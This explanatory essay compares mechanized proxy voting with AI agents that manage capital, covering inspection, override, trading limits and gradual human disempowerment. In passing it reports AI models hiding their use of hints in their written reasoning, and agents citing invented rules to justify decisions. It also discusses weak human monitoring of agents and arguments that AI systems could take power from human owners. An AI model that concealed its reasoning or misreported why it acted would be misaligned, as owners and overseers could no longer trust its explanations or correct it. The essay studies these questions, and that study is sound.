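Reading an agent's explanation is easier than running it 200 times, but the explanation may be wrong. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these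 cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it earned a reward for following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. An owner who read only the reasoning would have missed nearly every case in those five settings.

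A model could easily use those hints without showing any work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the test in August 2025 with some hints that a model had to work through step by step, and the reasoning almost always revealed those hints. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, compared automated monitors across 24 test environments and found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning did considerably better than those given only its actions and answers. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, especially about complicated decisions, but a short explanation for a simple trade deserves little trust.

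In early tests, DX's agents cited invented rules when explaining their decisions. The explanations exposed a fault that a list of trades would have hidden, but they couldn't show whether an invented rule had caused a sale or the agent had made it up to justify the sale.

People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. With an AI agent, an investigator can at least rerun the decision with the options in a different order.

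All of this depends on access. Replaying a decision requires the same model, data and instructions, and the model may be unavailable because developers retire old ones. An agent might also behave differently if the test looks artificial. Logs are useless if nobody reads them, as happened with Knight Capital's 97 emails. Most importantly, the agent and its logs belong to whoever runs it, so an AI agent could be easier to examine than a human manager and still be just as closed to outsiders.

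### Secrecy and inspection

Owners have a better reason to keep trades secret than to keep votes secret. If other traders learn that the invented fund's agent is about to buy $15 million of a company's shares, they can buy first and sell to it at a higher price. A 0.5% rise would cost the fund $75,000. Similarly, the SEC's reason for publishing holdings less often is that outsiders can use the data in ways that raise a fund's costs. Toppan Merrill's *New N-PX reporting requirements for 13F filers (Institutional Investment Managers)* notes that managers can also ask to keep some of their 13F holdings confidential to protect a strategy.

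A fund that reveals its votes after a meeting gives others much less to exploit, because the votes have been counted and nobody can use the information to charge the fund more for the shares it buys. Since disclosing votes does funds little harm, its success doesn't show that owners of AI-managed capital would accept as much transparency.

Publishing an agent's rule could be even more costly. Someone who had the model and its instructions could predict its orders, or test news stories on it until one made it buy. Rivals could use replays to exploit the agent as easily as investigators could use them to examine it. Publishing trades after a long delay would help, but a rival could still work out the strategy from old orders if it hadn't changed.

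Inspection avoids part of this problem because a few outsiders see everything and publish only their conclusions. The SEC's monthly holdings data already work somewhat like this. So did the research by Hu and colleagues on custom policies, which was possible only because they had Glass Lewis's private records.

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators inside access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

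The comparison with bank examiners somewhat overstates the inspectors' independence, since a bank can't choose its examiner or withdraw the examiner's access. The arrangement also covers Anthropic's own models and practices, not the accounts of customers who use those models to trade. An inspector of AI-managed capital would need the owner's mandate, the agent's logs and a working copy of the agent, and six people could examine only a few such agents closely. Fund votes need no inspectors, because anyone can look them up on Form N-PX.

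## How easily can the owner overrule each delegate?

An inspector can find a fault in an agent's decisions, but only the owner, or someone acting for the owner, can overrule them. That power is useful only if someone notices a bad decision while it is still easy to change. Bad decisions are hard to notice in both mechanized voting and AI-managed capital, but they are easy to change in mechanized voting and hard to change when an AI agent manages capital.

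### Changing the ballot, the proxy or the policy

The simplest override is to open the pre-filled ballot and choose a different answer, which takes a few minutes and leaves the other votes unchanged. Even after auto-submission, a fund can normally replace its vote until the deadline, and it may want to because companies sometimes publish new arguments shortly before a meeting. In 2020 the SEC suggested that advisers consider disclosing how they handle automated votes in that situation, but it withdrew the guidance in 2022, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *SEC Rescinds Certain Rules Governing Proxy Voting Advice*.

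Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders*, a shareholder can also ordinarily revoke the proxy itself before the vote. The exception is a proxy that states it is irrevocable and whose holder has a legally sufficient interest in the shares or the company, such as a lender that has taken the shares as collateral. Even without revocation, a proxy lapses after three years unless it provides for a longer period.

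Delaware courts read this exception narrowly, as Laster (2022) explained in *Hawkins v. Daniel*. In 1997 the founder of a drug venture gave three people an irrevocable proxy over all the shares of the company that controlled the venture. A partnership then bought 75% of those shares and agreed to be bound by the proxy. More than two decades later, the partnership's largest investor wanted it to sell the shares free of the proxy, but one of the three proxy holders argued that any buyer would be bound too. Laster ruled that the proxy would not bind an outside buyer because the document didn't plainly say that it would. An owner who grants an irrevocable proxy gives up the oversight that comes with being able to end it, so courts resolve any ambiguity in the owner's favor.

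The bids in that case give a rough idea of what this power is worth. The investor's husband proposed paying $12 million to $15 million for the shares without the proxy. The only other bidder assumed the proxy would stay and valued the whole partnership at a little over $6 million. Both bidders had a stake in the dispute, so neither figure is a neutral appraisal.

The slowest override is to rewrite the voting policy for next year, which can alter hundreds of future ballots at once.

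All of these options belong to the fund, and its investors can't use them unless it offers pass-through voting. Hu and colleagues cite BlackRock's report that clients with about $700 billion of the $3 trillion eligible have chosen to vote for themselves. Most of these clients are institutions. Other investors can complain or take their money out.

### Do funds use the override?

Daly doubts that advisers override proxy advisors' defaults often enough. They can do so, Daly said, "but we all know how much effort it takes". The speech gives no figures, but the Glass Lewis data allow a partial check.

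Hu and colleagues studied 4.8 million ballots from 333 institutions, treating submission by hand as a sign of attention. They tested this on funds that used the benchmark policy. Nearly all of these funds' auto-submitted ballots matched the benchmark on every item, compared with about 75% of those submitted by hand. Manual submission is therefore associated with more independent choices, but staff who submitted ballots themselves still usually left every recommendation in place. They may have agreed with the recommendations or just deferred to them.

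The measure can err in both directions. Someone may read a ballot carefully, agree with it and let the platform send it, while someone else may click "submit" without reading anything.

Funds on Glass Lewis's benchmark policy submitted about a fifth of their ballots by hand, and funds on custom policies submitted nearly two fifths. Since about 80% of funds had custom policies, funds did much of their overruling of the benchmark before any ballot existed, by adopting a policy of their own.

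Funds also paid more attention to contested meetings. Compared with its other ballots in the same year, a fund was about 6 percentage points more likely to submit a ballot by hand if Glass Lewis opposed management on any item, and about 3 points more likely if ISS did. The increase was nearly 14 points at special meetings, which companies call outside the annual schedule, often to approve a merger. Manual voting rose sharply when a company had its first contested meeting and had not been rising beforehand, so the contest itself probably caused the increase. Adding 14 points to the overall rate of 36% would still leave the software to submit about half of the ballots at special meetings.

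The shift towards contested meetings was larger for funds with custom policies. At special meetings, it exceeded that of other funds by about 12 points. Hu and colleagues explain this with a model in which a fund's gain from passing a proposal is

$$(X + \beta Y)\,s$$

Here *X* is the proposal's value to every shareholder, *Y* is a feature this fund also cares about, *β* is how much it cares, and *s* is how much the proposal matters to the fund. A benchmark recommendation estimates only *X*, while a custom one estimates *X* + *βY*. A fund with a custom policy sees both, and when they differ, it knows to look more closely at the proposal. For example, the benchmark recommendation might be to vote against a director who sits on too many boards, while the custom one is to vote for the same director because the board watches climate risks closely.

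Funds with custom policies may care more about voting, so Hu and colleagues compared funds that submitted the same overall share of ballots by hand. Those with custom policies still focused more of their attention on contested meetings. But custom policies can also replace attention. In the few fund families that had funds both with and without custom policies, those with them were 14 percentage points less likely to vote by hand.

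The least attentive funds, 1.4% of the total, had picked a ready-made policy from Glass Lewis's menu. They rarely submitted more than 5 to 7% of their ballots by hand, even at contested meetings. Among proxy voters, they are probably the closest match to an owner who buys a standard AI agent and leaves it running.

### The Toews case

The SEC (2022) found that from January 2017 to January 2022, Toews Corporation, an investment adviser, had a service provider vote its funds' shares for every management proposal and against every shareholder proposal. The instruction applied at more than 200 meetings, and nobody at Toews looked at the proxy materials for any of them. Toews agreed to pay $150,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

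Lack of time hardly explains this. Two hundred meetings in five years is 40 a year. With ten items per meeting and five minutes per item, a full review would have taken about 33 hours a year.

SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented. According to Seward & Kissel (2022), they worried that people would read the order as a ban on standing instructions, which would raise costs for small advisers. Their concern was reasonable, since a simple rule can serve a client well if somebody has thought about it. But the SEC also asserted that Toews had departed from the voting practices it disclosed to investors, as Ropes & Gray's *Dan O’Connor and George Raine Discuss SEC Proxy Voting Practices* (2022) notes. The case is therefore better evidence that a right to override can go unused for years than that standing instructions are inherently wrong.

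### Formal and real authority

Toews kept formal authority over its votes, but the standing instruction decided them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how one party can hold the right to decide while another effectively decides. In the model, an owner and a delegate must choose one of several projects that look identical at first, some of which would be disastrous. Both investigate. The owner learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the delegate with probability *e*.

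If the owner is informed, the owner picks the project that is best for the owner, worth *B*. If only the delegate is informed, the delegate proposes a personal favorite. The owner could refuse, but would then have to choose blindly or do nothing, so the owner approves. The delegate's favorite is worth *αB* to the owner on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The owner's expected gain is

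$$u = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of the owner's investigation. The delegate has real authority whenever the delegate is informed and the owner isn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose *B* is $100 and the delegate is informed 90% of the time. The table shows the owner's gain before the cost of investigating.

| | Owner informed 5% of the time | Owner informed 0.3% of the time |
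|---|---|---|
| Interests agree well (*α* = 0.9) | $82 | $81 |
| Interests agree poorly (*α* = 0.3) | $31 | $27 |

A rarely informed owner depends almost entirely on how well the delegate's interests match their own. Being informed 5% of the time instead of 0.3% helps the owner a little, but having a better-matched delegate helps far more.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to a delegate. An owner with too many decisions can't learn enough about each one, and an urgent decision leaves no time to investigate. Both apply much more to an agent that trades all day than to a voting policy. In their model, a delegate who expects to be overruled also puts less effort into finding good projects, which gives the owner a reason not to interfere. This reason seems weaker for an AI agent, whose operator can instruct it to do the research.

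A low rate of refusal doesn't prove that the owner has lost control. The online essay *Rubber stamp errors* distinguishes a powerless rubber stamp from a powerful one, which almost never refuses because the delegate never proposes anything it expects the owner to refuse. A proxy advisor that wants to keep its clients may behave like this delegate, and so might an AI agent trained to respect its owner's wishes. But a delegate that expects nobody to look has little reason to worry about refusal, so the threat of refusal depends on the owner checking some decisions.

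### What 1,500 reviews can cover

Suppose the invented fund's staff can properly review 1,500 decisions a year, or about six every trading day. They pick these decisions at random, and the delegate gets 1% of its decisions wrong.

| | Votes | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 30,000 | 500,000 |
| Share that staff review | 5% | 0.3% |
| Wrong decisions | 300 | 5,000 |
| Wrong decisions that staff find | 15 | 15 |
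| Wrong decisions that staff miss | 285 | 4,985 |

To review 5% of the orders, the staff would have to check 25,000 a year, nearly 17 times as many as they can manage.

Random review is better for measuring the error rate than for catching individual errors. If the staff find 15 errors in 1,500 randomly chosen decisions, the error rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.5%, and this estimate is equally precise for votes and orders. They would soon notice if the rate jumped to 5%, but they would still miss nearly all the individual mistakes.

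In voting, the staff can do much better by choosing what to review. They know weeks ahead what each company will put to a vote, and a merger or a rival slate of directors is easy to spot. In the data that Hu and colleagues used, 7.5% of meetings were special meetings, 2.6% involved an activist campaign, and 7.6% included a shareholder proposal. If the fund's 3,000 meetings followed the same pattern, at most about 530 would fall into any of these groups, and the staff could review two or three items at each.

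Owners could also sort an agent's orders, for instance by checking the largest first, which would catch a single reckless purchase. But no individual order would stand out if the agent built the same position through many small orders, or bought shares in 50 banks that all depend on one regional property market.

An agent that runs a business is harder still to monitor, because the staff can't list all its possible decisions in advance and so can't set an alert for each type. At the Stockholm café, nobody had thought of decisions about eggs. The agent also chooses when to act. A fund can put extra people on its votes in April and May, but it doesn't know when an agent will sign an unusual contract.

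### Before and after the deadline

The owner can change a vote before the deadline for almost nothing, but can only offset a completed trade, which costs money. If the agent buys $5 million of the wrong shares and the price has fallen 0.5% by the time staff sell them, undoing the purchase costs $25,000 plus fees. Until the sale, the fund also can't use that money to buy what it should have bought.

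The owner can reverse other decisions only if someone else agrees. A supplier with a signed contract can insist on payment or ask for compensation to release the fund. A worker wrongly dismissed by an agent may already have another job, and an offer to return doesn't make up for the lost wages.

After the deadline, though, a vote can be harder to undo than a trade. The owner has a long time to prevent a mistaken vote, such as one for a merger, but almost no way to repair it afterward. The owner usually has little time to prevent a mistaken trade but can repair it later, which costs more the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

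### How people supervise AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents offer the best evidence on how people use an override that is always available. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, an agent writes and runs code, and users can approve each action or let the agent continue without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

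Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving everything in advance to watching and stepping in. That is encouraging, and resembles how funds leave routine ballots to the software and review the contested ones themselves. But the figures don't measure how many mistakes users failed to interrupt.

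People supervised agents less closely on harder tasks. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions looked irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 500,000 actions a year would take 4,000 irreversible ones, more than twice as many as the fund's staff could review. The figure for a trading agent would probably be higher, because nearly half the sample was software work, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code.

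Requiring a person to approve each action is a weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test how well people check, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

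An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the results to justify making the automated check the default. Even so, these weaknesses alone can't explain such a wide gap. Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safer, but points out that the automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

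An equally good check on the invented fund's orders would stop 4,450 of the 5,000 wrong ones, compared with the 15 that the staff would find. That estimate is too optimistic, though, because a bad purchase usually looks like a good one until the price falls, whereas a command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who reads it.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. They may have rejected some plans only to refine them. But a plan, like a voting policy, lets people judge a whole course of action when they expect to make a decision. In 2019, regulators considered banning auto-submission to make funds do more research, which would have pushed funds towards single decisions. Hu and colleagues warn that funds forced to handle every ballot might have less time for the important ones, and the results from Claude Code make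 that worry more plausible.

### Is an off switch enough?

Some owners may feel they don't need to review an agent's decisions as long as they can turn it off. This view has some support in proxy law, since Laster treats the power to end a proxy as a form of oversight in itself. Turning the agent off also stops an error from growing, which matters a great deal when the agent acts every minute.

The power to overrule a delegate is useful only if the owner knows when to use it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the owner can reverse any of the delegate's decisions, but the delegate still has real authority whenever the owner is uninformed. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study were looking at a dangerous command that they could have stopped with one click. An owner who reads a monthly summary has much less information than they did.

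An off switch also stops everything the agent does, whereas a fund can change one vote on a ballot and leave the other nine alone. An owner who dislikes one order in a hundred won't shut down an agent that handles the rest well, particularly if nobody on the staff still knows how to do its job. As the agent becomes more useful, the owner loses more by switching it off and will tolerate more bad decisions before doing so.

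Switching off an agent doesn't undo what it has done. A fund that revokes a proxy has the same shares as before and can cast the vote itself. But if it stops an agent that has borrowed $1 billion to buy shares, it still has the debt and the shares, and someone must decide at once what to do with them. Stopping halfway can make matters worse, for instance if the agent has bought one side of a hedge (a pair of positions meant to offset each other) but not the other.

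How much an off switch protects an owner depends on what the agent leaves behind. An agent that holds a broad range of listed shares without borrowing leaves a portfolio that the owner can keep for months while finding a replacement. An off switch might be nearly enough in that case, provided that someone checks the results regularly. It protects the owner less if the agent runs a business, because there are staff who expect wages within days, suppliers with signed orders and customers who have already paid.

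## Could AI-managed capital be given the safeguards that voting has?

An owner worried about what an agent will leave behind could restrict it before it starts by writing four features of mechanized voting into its mandate: a delay before each decision takes effect, a short list of possible actions, regular publication, and the right to revoke the delegate's authority.

### A wait before large actions

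The owner of the invented fund could require a two-day wait before any order above $500,000, any loan, or any contract longer than a year, so that staff could see the planned action and cancel it if necessary. If 1,000 of the agent's 500,000 orders a year were that large, staff could review all of them, since they can review 1,500 decisions a year.

The cost depends on how quickly the agent's information loses its value. Suppose the large orders average $1 million, and prices move 0.1% in the direction the agent expected during the two days. The fund then misses gains of 0.1% on $1 billion of orders, or $1 million a year. An agent that trades on the morning's news would lose much more, and one that buys shares to hold for ten years would lose almost nothing.

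Like checking the largest orders first, this wait misses positions that the agent builds from many small orders, though the owner could partly fix this by adding up all orders for the same share. Waiting can also do harm if the agent needs to sell quickly in a crash, so the owner would probably exempt actions that reduce risk. Those actions are hard to define, because selling one half of a hedge can look like a reduction in risk. The wait is also useful only if staff read carefully, and most testers in the Claude Code study didn't.

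### Limits on size and type

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) runs Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, one of the world's largest investment funds, under detailed limits. Norway's finance ministry sets the main ones, and the central bank's board adds others. NBIM's *Risk management* gives each limit beside the fund's actual position. Some of them would suit an AI agent:

| What the limit covers | Maximum | End of 2025 |
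|---|---|---|
| Expected deviation from the benchmark's return | 1.25 percentage points | 0.4 |
| Votes in one listed company (real estate excepted) | 10% | 9.7% |
| Borrowing, relative to shares and bonds | 5% | 0.1% |
| Unlisted real estate | 7% of the fund | 1.8% |
| Assets with one external manager | 0.5% of the fund | 0.2% |

The benchmark here is a market index, and the deviation limit means the fund's return is expected to differ from the index's by more than 1.25 percentage points in only about one year out of three. A limit like this would catch the portfolio of 50 small banks from earlier, even if nobody had thought about banks, because its returns would differ greatly from those of any broad index. But NBIM uses past prices to estimate the deviation, and these may not predict a new kind of crisis. It acknowledges that no single measure captures the risks, and also runs stress tests.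 The limit would probably miss an agent that lost 0.02% a day through needless trading, since its holdings would look normal. It also couldn't be applied to an agent that runs a café, because there is no index to compare the café with.

Norges Bank must also approve every financial instrument, market and government bond issuer in advance. Under a rule like this, an agent may do only what is on an approved list, so a gap in the mandate leaves it with too little freedom instead of too much. A list of approved products would have stopped the egg order in Stockholm. But the agent can't take a good opportunity that nobody listed, and staff have to keep the list up to date.

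Very tight limits can be expensive. Norway's finance ministry estimates that the fund, now worth 21,300 billion kroner, would be 400 to 600 billion smaller without active management, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*. A ban on departing from the index would have cost about 2 to 3% of the fund's present value. The actual limits seem to cost far less, because the fund stays well inside most of them. The ownership cap may be an exception, since the largest stake has nearly reached it. Human managers earned those gains under strict limits, which is modest evidence that an AI agent's owner could impose limits and still get good returns.

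Under a rule from 2010, American brokers with direct access to an exchange must check each order and block any that exceeds preset credit or capital thresholds, falls outside set limits on price or size, or looks like a duplicate. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the rule applies whether a trader or a program enters the order. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks. It may buy the software from someone else, but not from the customer whose orders the software checks. The same separation makes sense for an AI agent, which shouldn't be able to adjust the program that limits it.

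Automated checks take only a fraction of a second, but they work only as well as their settings allow. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets meant to sell $58 million of shares and mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it, according to the FCA, a British financial regulator that later fined the firm £27.8 million. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, and the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended.

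The American rule was already in force when Knight Capital's software ran out of control, and the SEC charged Knight with violating it. *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the American broker regulator FINRA, describes firms that still set unreasonable limits and others that let an exchange choose their thresholds.

### Publishing the limits instead of the trades

Owners have good reasons to keep an agent's trades secret, but they can publish useful information without revealing orders, as NBIM does with its list of limits and positions. The Norwegian government wants the fund's managers to be as open as they can be without compromising the mandate. An agent's owner could publish a similar list every month, along with the number of orders the automatic checks blocked and the number that staff cancelled. Rivals could hardly reconstruct a strategy from that, so the added burden would mostly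 be clerical work.

If the owner published figures for only a single day, such as December 31, an agent could borrow heavily for eleven months and repay everything in December. The owner should therefore publish the highest value in each period, and outside inspectors could check the figures against the agent's logs. Even accurate figures would only show whether the agent stayed within its limits, and an agent can make many bad decisions without exceeding them.

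### Suspension and replacement

The owner can already switch the agent off, so the mandate mainly has to specify when that should happen and who takes over. One approach is to cap each agent's share of the money, as Norway does with external managers. A fund that gives no manager more than 0.5% of its money can dismiss any of them without much disruption. If the invented fund split its $1 billion equally among 20 agents, dismissing one would affect only $50 million. The fund would have to pay for 20 agents, though, and if they all used the same model, they might all make the same mistake on the same day.

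An automatic trigger could suspend an agent that falls too far behind an index. Suppose, as before, that the gap between the fund's daily return and the index's has a standard deviation of 0.1%, or about 0.46% over a month of 21 trading days. If the owner sets the trigger at two monthly standard deviations, or about 0.92% behind the index, a faultless agent would set it off by chance about once every four years. An agent with a fault that costs the fund 0.02% a day would set it off in about 14% of months, so the fault would continue for seven months on average before the agent was suspended. By then the fund would have lost about $30 million.

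A tighter trigger would catch the fault sooner but would suspend good agents more often. Either way, the fund needs a substitute for the suspended agent. An index fund is the obvious substitute for an agent that manages listed shares, but nothing that simple can take over a business.

### What caution costs an owner

In voting, these safeguards put a fund at little disadvantage because all votes are counted on the same date. A fund that spends three weeks on a ballot does no worse than one that spends a minute. In investing, an owner who waits may earn less than one who acts immediately.

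Suppose that reviewing the agent's decisions costs the invented fund $5 million a year in lost return. Review prevents a failure that has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost the fund $100 million. If the failure also does $200 million of harm to other people, the sums look very different to the owner and to society:

| | Loss if the agent fails | Expected loss prevented each year | Yearly cost of review |
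|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $100 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Owner and everyone else | $300 million | $6 million | $5 million |

The owner drops the review, although society would be better off with it. A cautious owner might pay more than $2 million to avoid the risk, as people do when they buy insurance, but the review would cost this owner two and a half times the expected loss.

Competition makes it harder to be cautious. The review costs 0.5% of the fund a year, so if a rival without review earns 7% a year, the fund with review earns 6.5%. After 20 years, $1 billion has grown to $3.87 billion at the rival and $3.52 billion at the fund with review. If the risk of failure is 2% a year, about two thirds of funds without review would go 20 years without a failure. Clients comparing track records would mostly see funds without review that had done better.

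All these figures are invented, and at present caution may not lose owners any money. The agents in the largest real-money trial lost so much that an owner who had delayed every trade indefinitely would have done better. The objection becomes serious if agents improve enough that human review makes their decisions worse or delays them too long.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry from one owner to the whole economy. No AI system in their argument has to rebel or disobey. Their reasoning about the economy has five steps:

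1. **The economy serves people largely because it needs them.** Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers have received around 60% of GDP for over a century. People can buy what they want mainly because others pay for their work.
2. **AI could replace human thinking in general.** Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to more complex ones. If AI also does the complex ones better, workers have nowhere to move.
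3. **Firms have strong reasons to hand over decisions as well as tasks.** A firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that doesn't. Firms can copy AI systems cheaply, and they don't owe them a minimum wage or pay social security contributions for them. Once people expect automation, they also invest less in human skills, which speeds it up.
4. **Money and decisions move away from people.** Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so consumers have less influence over what firms produce. Strikes and boycotts lose their force too.
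5. **The economy drifts away from what people want.** In the milder version, people stay rich through capital ownership or state support but direct less and less of what happens. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and some can no longer afford necessities.

The mandates discussed so far would act on the third step by keeping people involved in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues favor rules of this kind, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI ownership of assets. But they expect such rules to be stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. A country that adopts the rules may also fall behind if others don't.

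Each step is plausible on its own, but the argument needs all of them, and the third depends on how expensive oversight is. If a check takes a millisecond or a delay loses no money, competition gives nobody a reason to drop oversight. The argument is strongest where an agent's decisions are too fast or too complicated for people to review at a reasonable price.

### Why owning the capital may not be enough

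Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) against the natural reply that people will stay in charge because they will still own everything. According to that reply, AI might do all the work, but the profits would go to human shareholders, who could give orders as the owners of the economy.

Millidge's main example is the landed aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, aristocrats held most of the capital and ran the government, and the new factories and railways needed enormous investment. That should have put them in a perfect position to benefit, but within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their relative power. Millidge gives several reasons for this decline and thinks they also apply to human owners in an AI economy.

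As capital shifted from land to factories, people who understood farmland were often poor judges of a steel mill. An aristocrat couldn't solve this by buying a bit of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily invest in. Even today, nobody can buy a share of every startup. Landowners also couldn't charge factory owners the full value of a site, since only the factory owners knew what it was worth. So some of the gains went to newcomers, who reinvested them.

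Even a small leak compounds. If 1% of the value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, Millidge argues, the original owners' share shrinks towards zero. A simple model shows how long this takes. Let *s* be the share of all capital that people own, *g* the yearly growth of capital, and *ℓ* the fraction of the returns on people's capital that leaks to AI agents. If the agents reinvest everything, then a year later the share is

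$$s' = s\,\frac{1 + g(1-\ell)}{1+g}$$

The table gives the time until people's share has halved.

| Leak | Capital grows 10% a year | Capital grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of returns | 760 years | 300 years |
| 10% of returns | 76 years | 30 years |
| 50% of returns | 15 years | 6 years |

As Millidge says, any leak eventually reduces humanity's share towards zero, but a 1% leak would take centuries to matter even in a very fast-growing economy. Millidge thinks the real leak is much larger, and that existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today. The argument depends mostly on that estimate, and the essay offers no data for it. The model also assumes that AI agents can own property. If they can't, the leaked value goes to other people, such as the founders of new companies, and humanity's share stays the same.

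Millidge's last reason, which applies even without a leak, is that shareholders know far less about a company than its managers do, and diversified shareholders have little reason to study any one firm. In practice, shareholders can prevent the worst abuses but not much else. AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones, so owners could lose real authority long before they lost any shares.

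In the essay, Millidge expects people to live better than they do now for decades, perhaps centuries, while their relative power declines. Millidge says that to keep control, people must prevent AI systems from replicating, trading and supporting themselves independently, partly through laws that require human oversight. Agents that do short, limited tasks would remain legal.

In replies to the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families that survived, and that most of the old landowning class has disappeared. Another reader disputed Millidge's claim that firms have little economic reason to build agents with long-term goals, arguing that an employee who can pursue a long project is worth more than one who can't. If that's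 right, a law against such agents would be expensive, which would give firms more reason to evade it.

The most important reply concerns whether owners can make AI systems share their aims. An aristocrat whose factory managers cared only about enriching him would have kept his share of the new economy. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes an argument that reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Millidge's. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return, and today's distribution of wealth lasts forever. Whether people's share shrinks or stays fixed therefore depends heavily on whether the agents work for their owners, which is what a mandate is supposed to ensure.

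### Law, dismissal and free delays

The voting calendar makes every competitor wait, and a law can do the same for investing. Under the American rule on order checks, for example, all brokers with direct access to an exchange must check their orders, so none gains a lawful advantage by skipping the check. A law that required review in the example above would cost each fund $5 million a year, but no fund would lose clients to a rival that skipped review.

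However, such a law has to cover everyone who competes. The rule on order checks doesn't apply to futures contracts, and an American law wouldn't bind a fund in another country. Kulveit and colleagues are right that covering everyone takes international agreement, but it takes less than they imply in markets where foreigners have to trade through local brokers, because a country can set conditions for access to its own exchange.

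Owners also keep the right to dismiss an agent, which is a safeguard against a bad one. It's a weaker safeguard against gradual disempowerment, because an owner who dismisses one agent will usually hire another. It also doesn't solve the problem Millidge raises, that owners may know too little to judge.

The best practical reply may be that waiting a week for the owner's approval makes little difference to the sale of an office building, a ten-year lease or a change in a pension fund's long-term mix of shares and bonds. These decisions are often the largest and the hardest to reverse. An owner could require human approval for all of them and let the agent handle small trades under automatic limits, without giving up much return.

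### A company for AI agents

Law can also let owners choose their own safeguards but make them pay for harm to others. This works only if victims can find the responsible owner, which is difficult when an agent can copy itself, hire other agents and vanish. To address this, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued.

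An agent could act for the company only with a digital certificate. The agent at the top could give others narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100, and withdraw them at any time. A public registry could also record limits, such as a maximum commitment of $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. People who deal with the agent would then help enforce its mandate. A seller's software would check the registry before accepting an order and reject any order beyond the limit, much as a credit card payment is declined when it exceeds the card's limit.

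Arbel and colleagues expect many sellers to demand registration but argue that the law should eventually require agents to register and businesses to verify them. Sellers' demands would not protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who never had a chance to check its registration. Some agents will also lie about who they act for, some customers prefer anonymity, and others would rather not ask.

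If the company causes harm, it pays damages from its own assets. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would deter the agents as well as the owners, because an agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal. This deterrent effect is untested, and it depends on agents behaving fairly consistently. Luna, the shop manager that forgot its own attendance policy, might not plan around the risk of a lawsuit.

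The owners would normally lose no more than they had put into the company, though courts could sometimes hold them personally liable, such as for fraud or when the company had far too little capital. Arbel and colleagues prefer this limited liability partly because it encourages people to register, but would accept stricter rules if those proved better in practice.

The review example shows why the amount of capital matters. Suppose the agent's company has $150 million in assets. A failure costs it $100 million, leaving $50 million for victims who have lost $200 million. The owner can lose at most $150 million, so the owner's expected loss is $3 million a year, which is still too little to justify a $5 million review. The company would need at least $250 million in assets before liability alone made the review worthwhile. A minimum capital requirement would therefore have to grow with the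 harm an agent could do. Compulsory insurance might also work, if insurers charged careless owners more.

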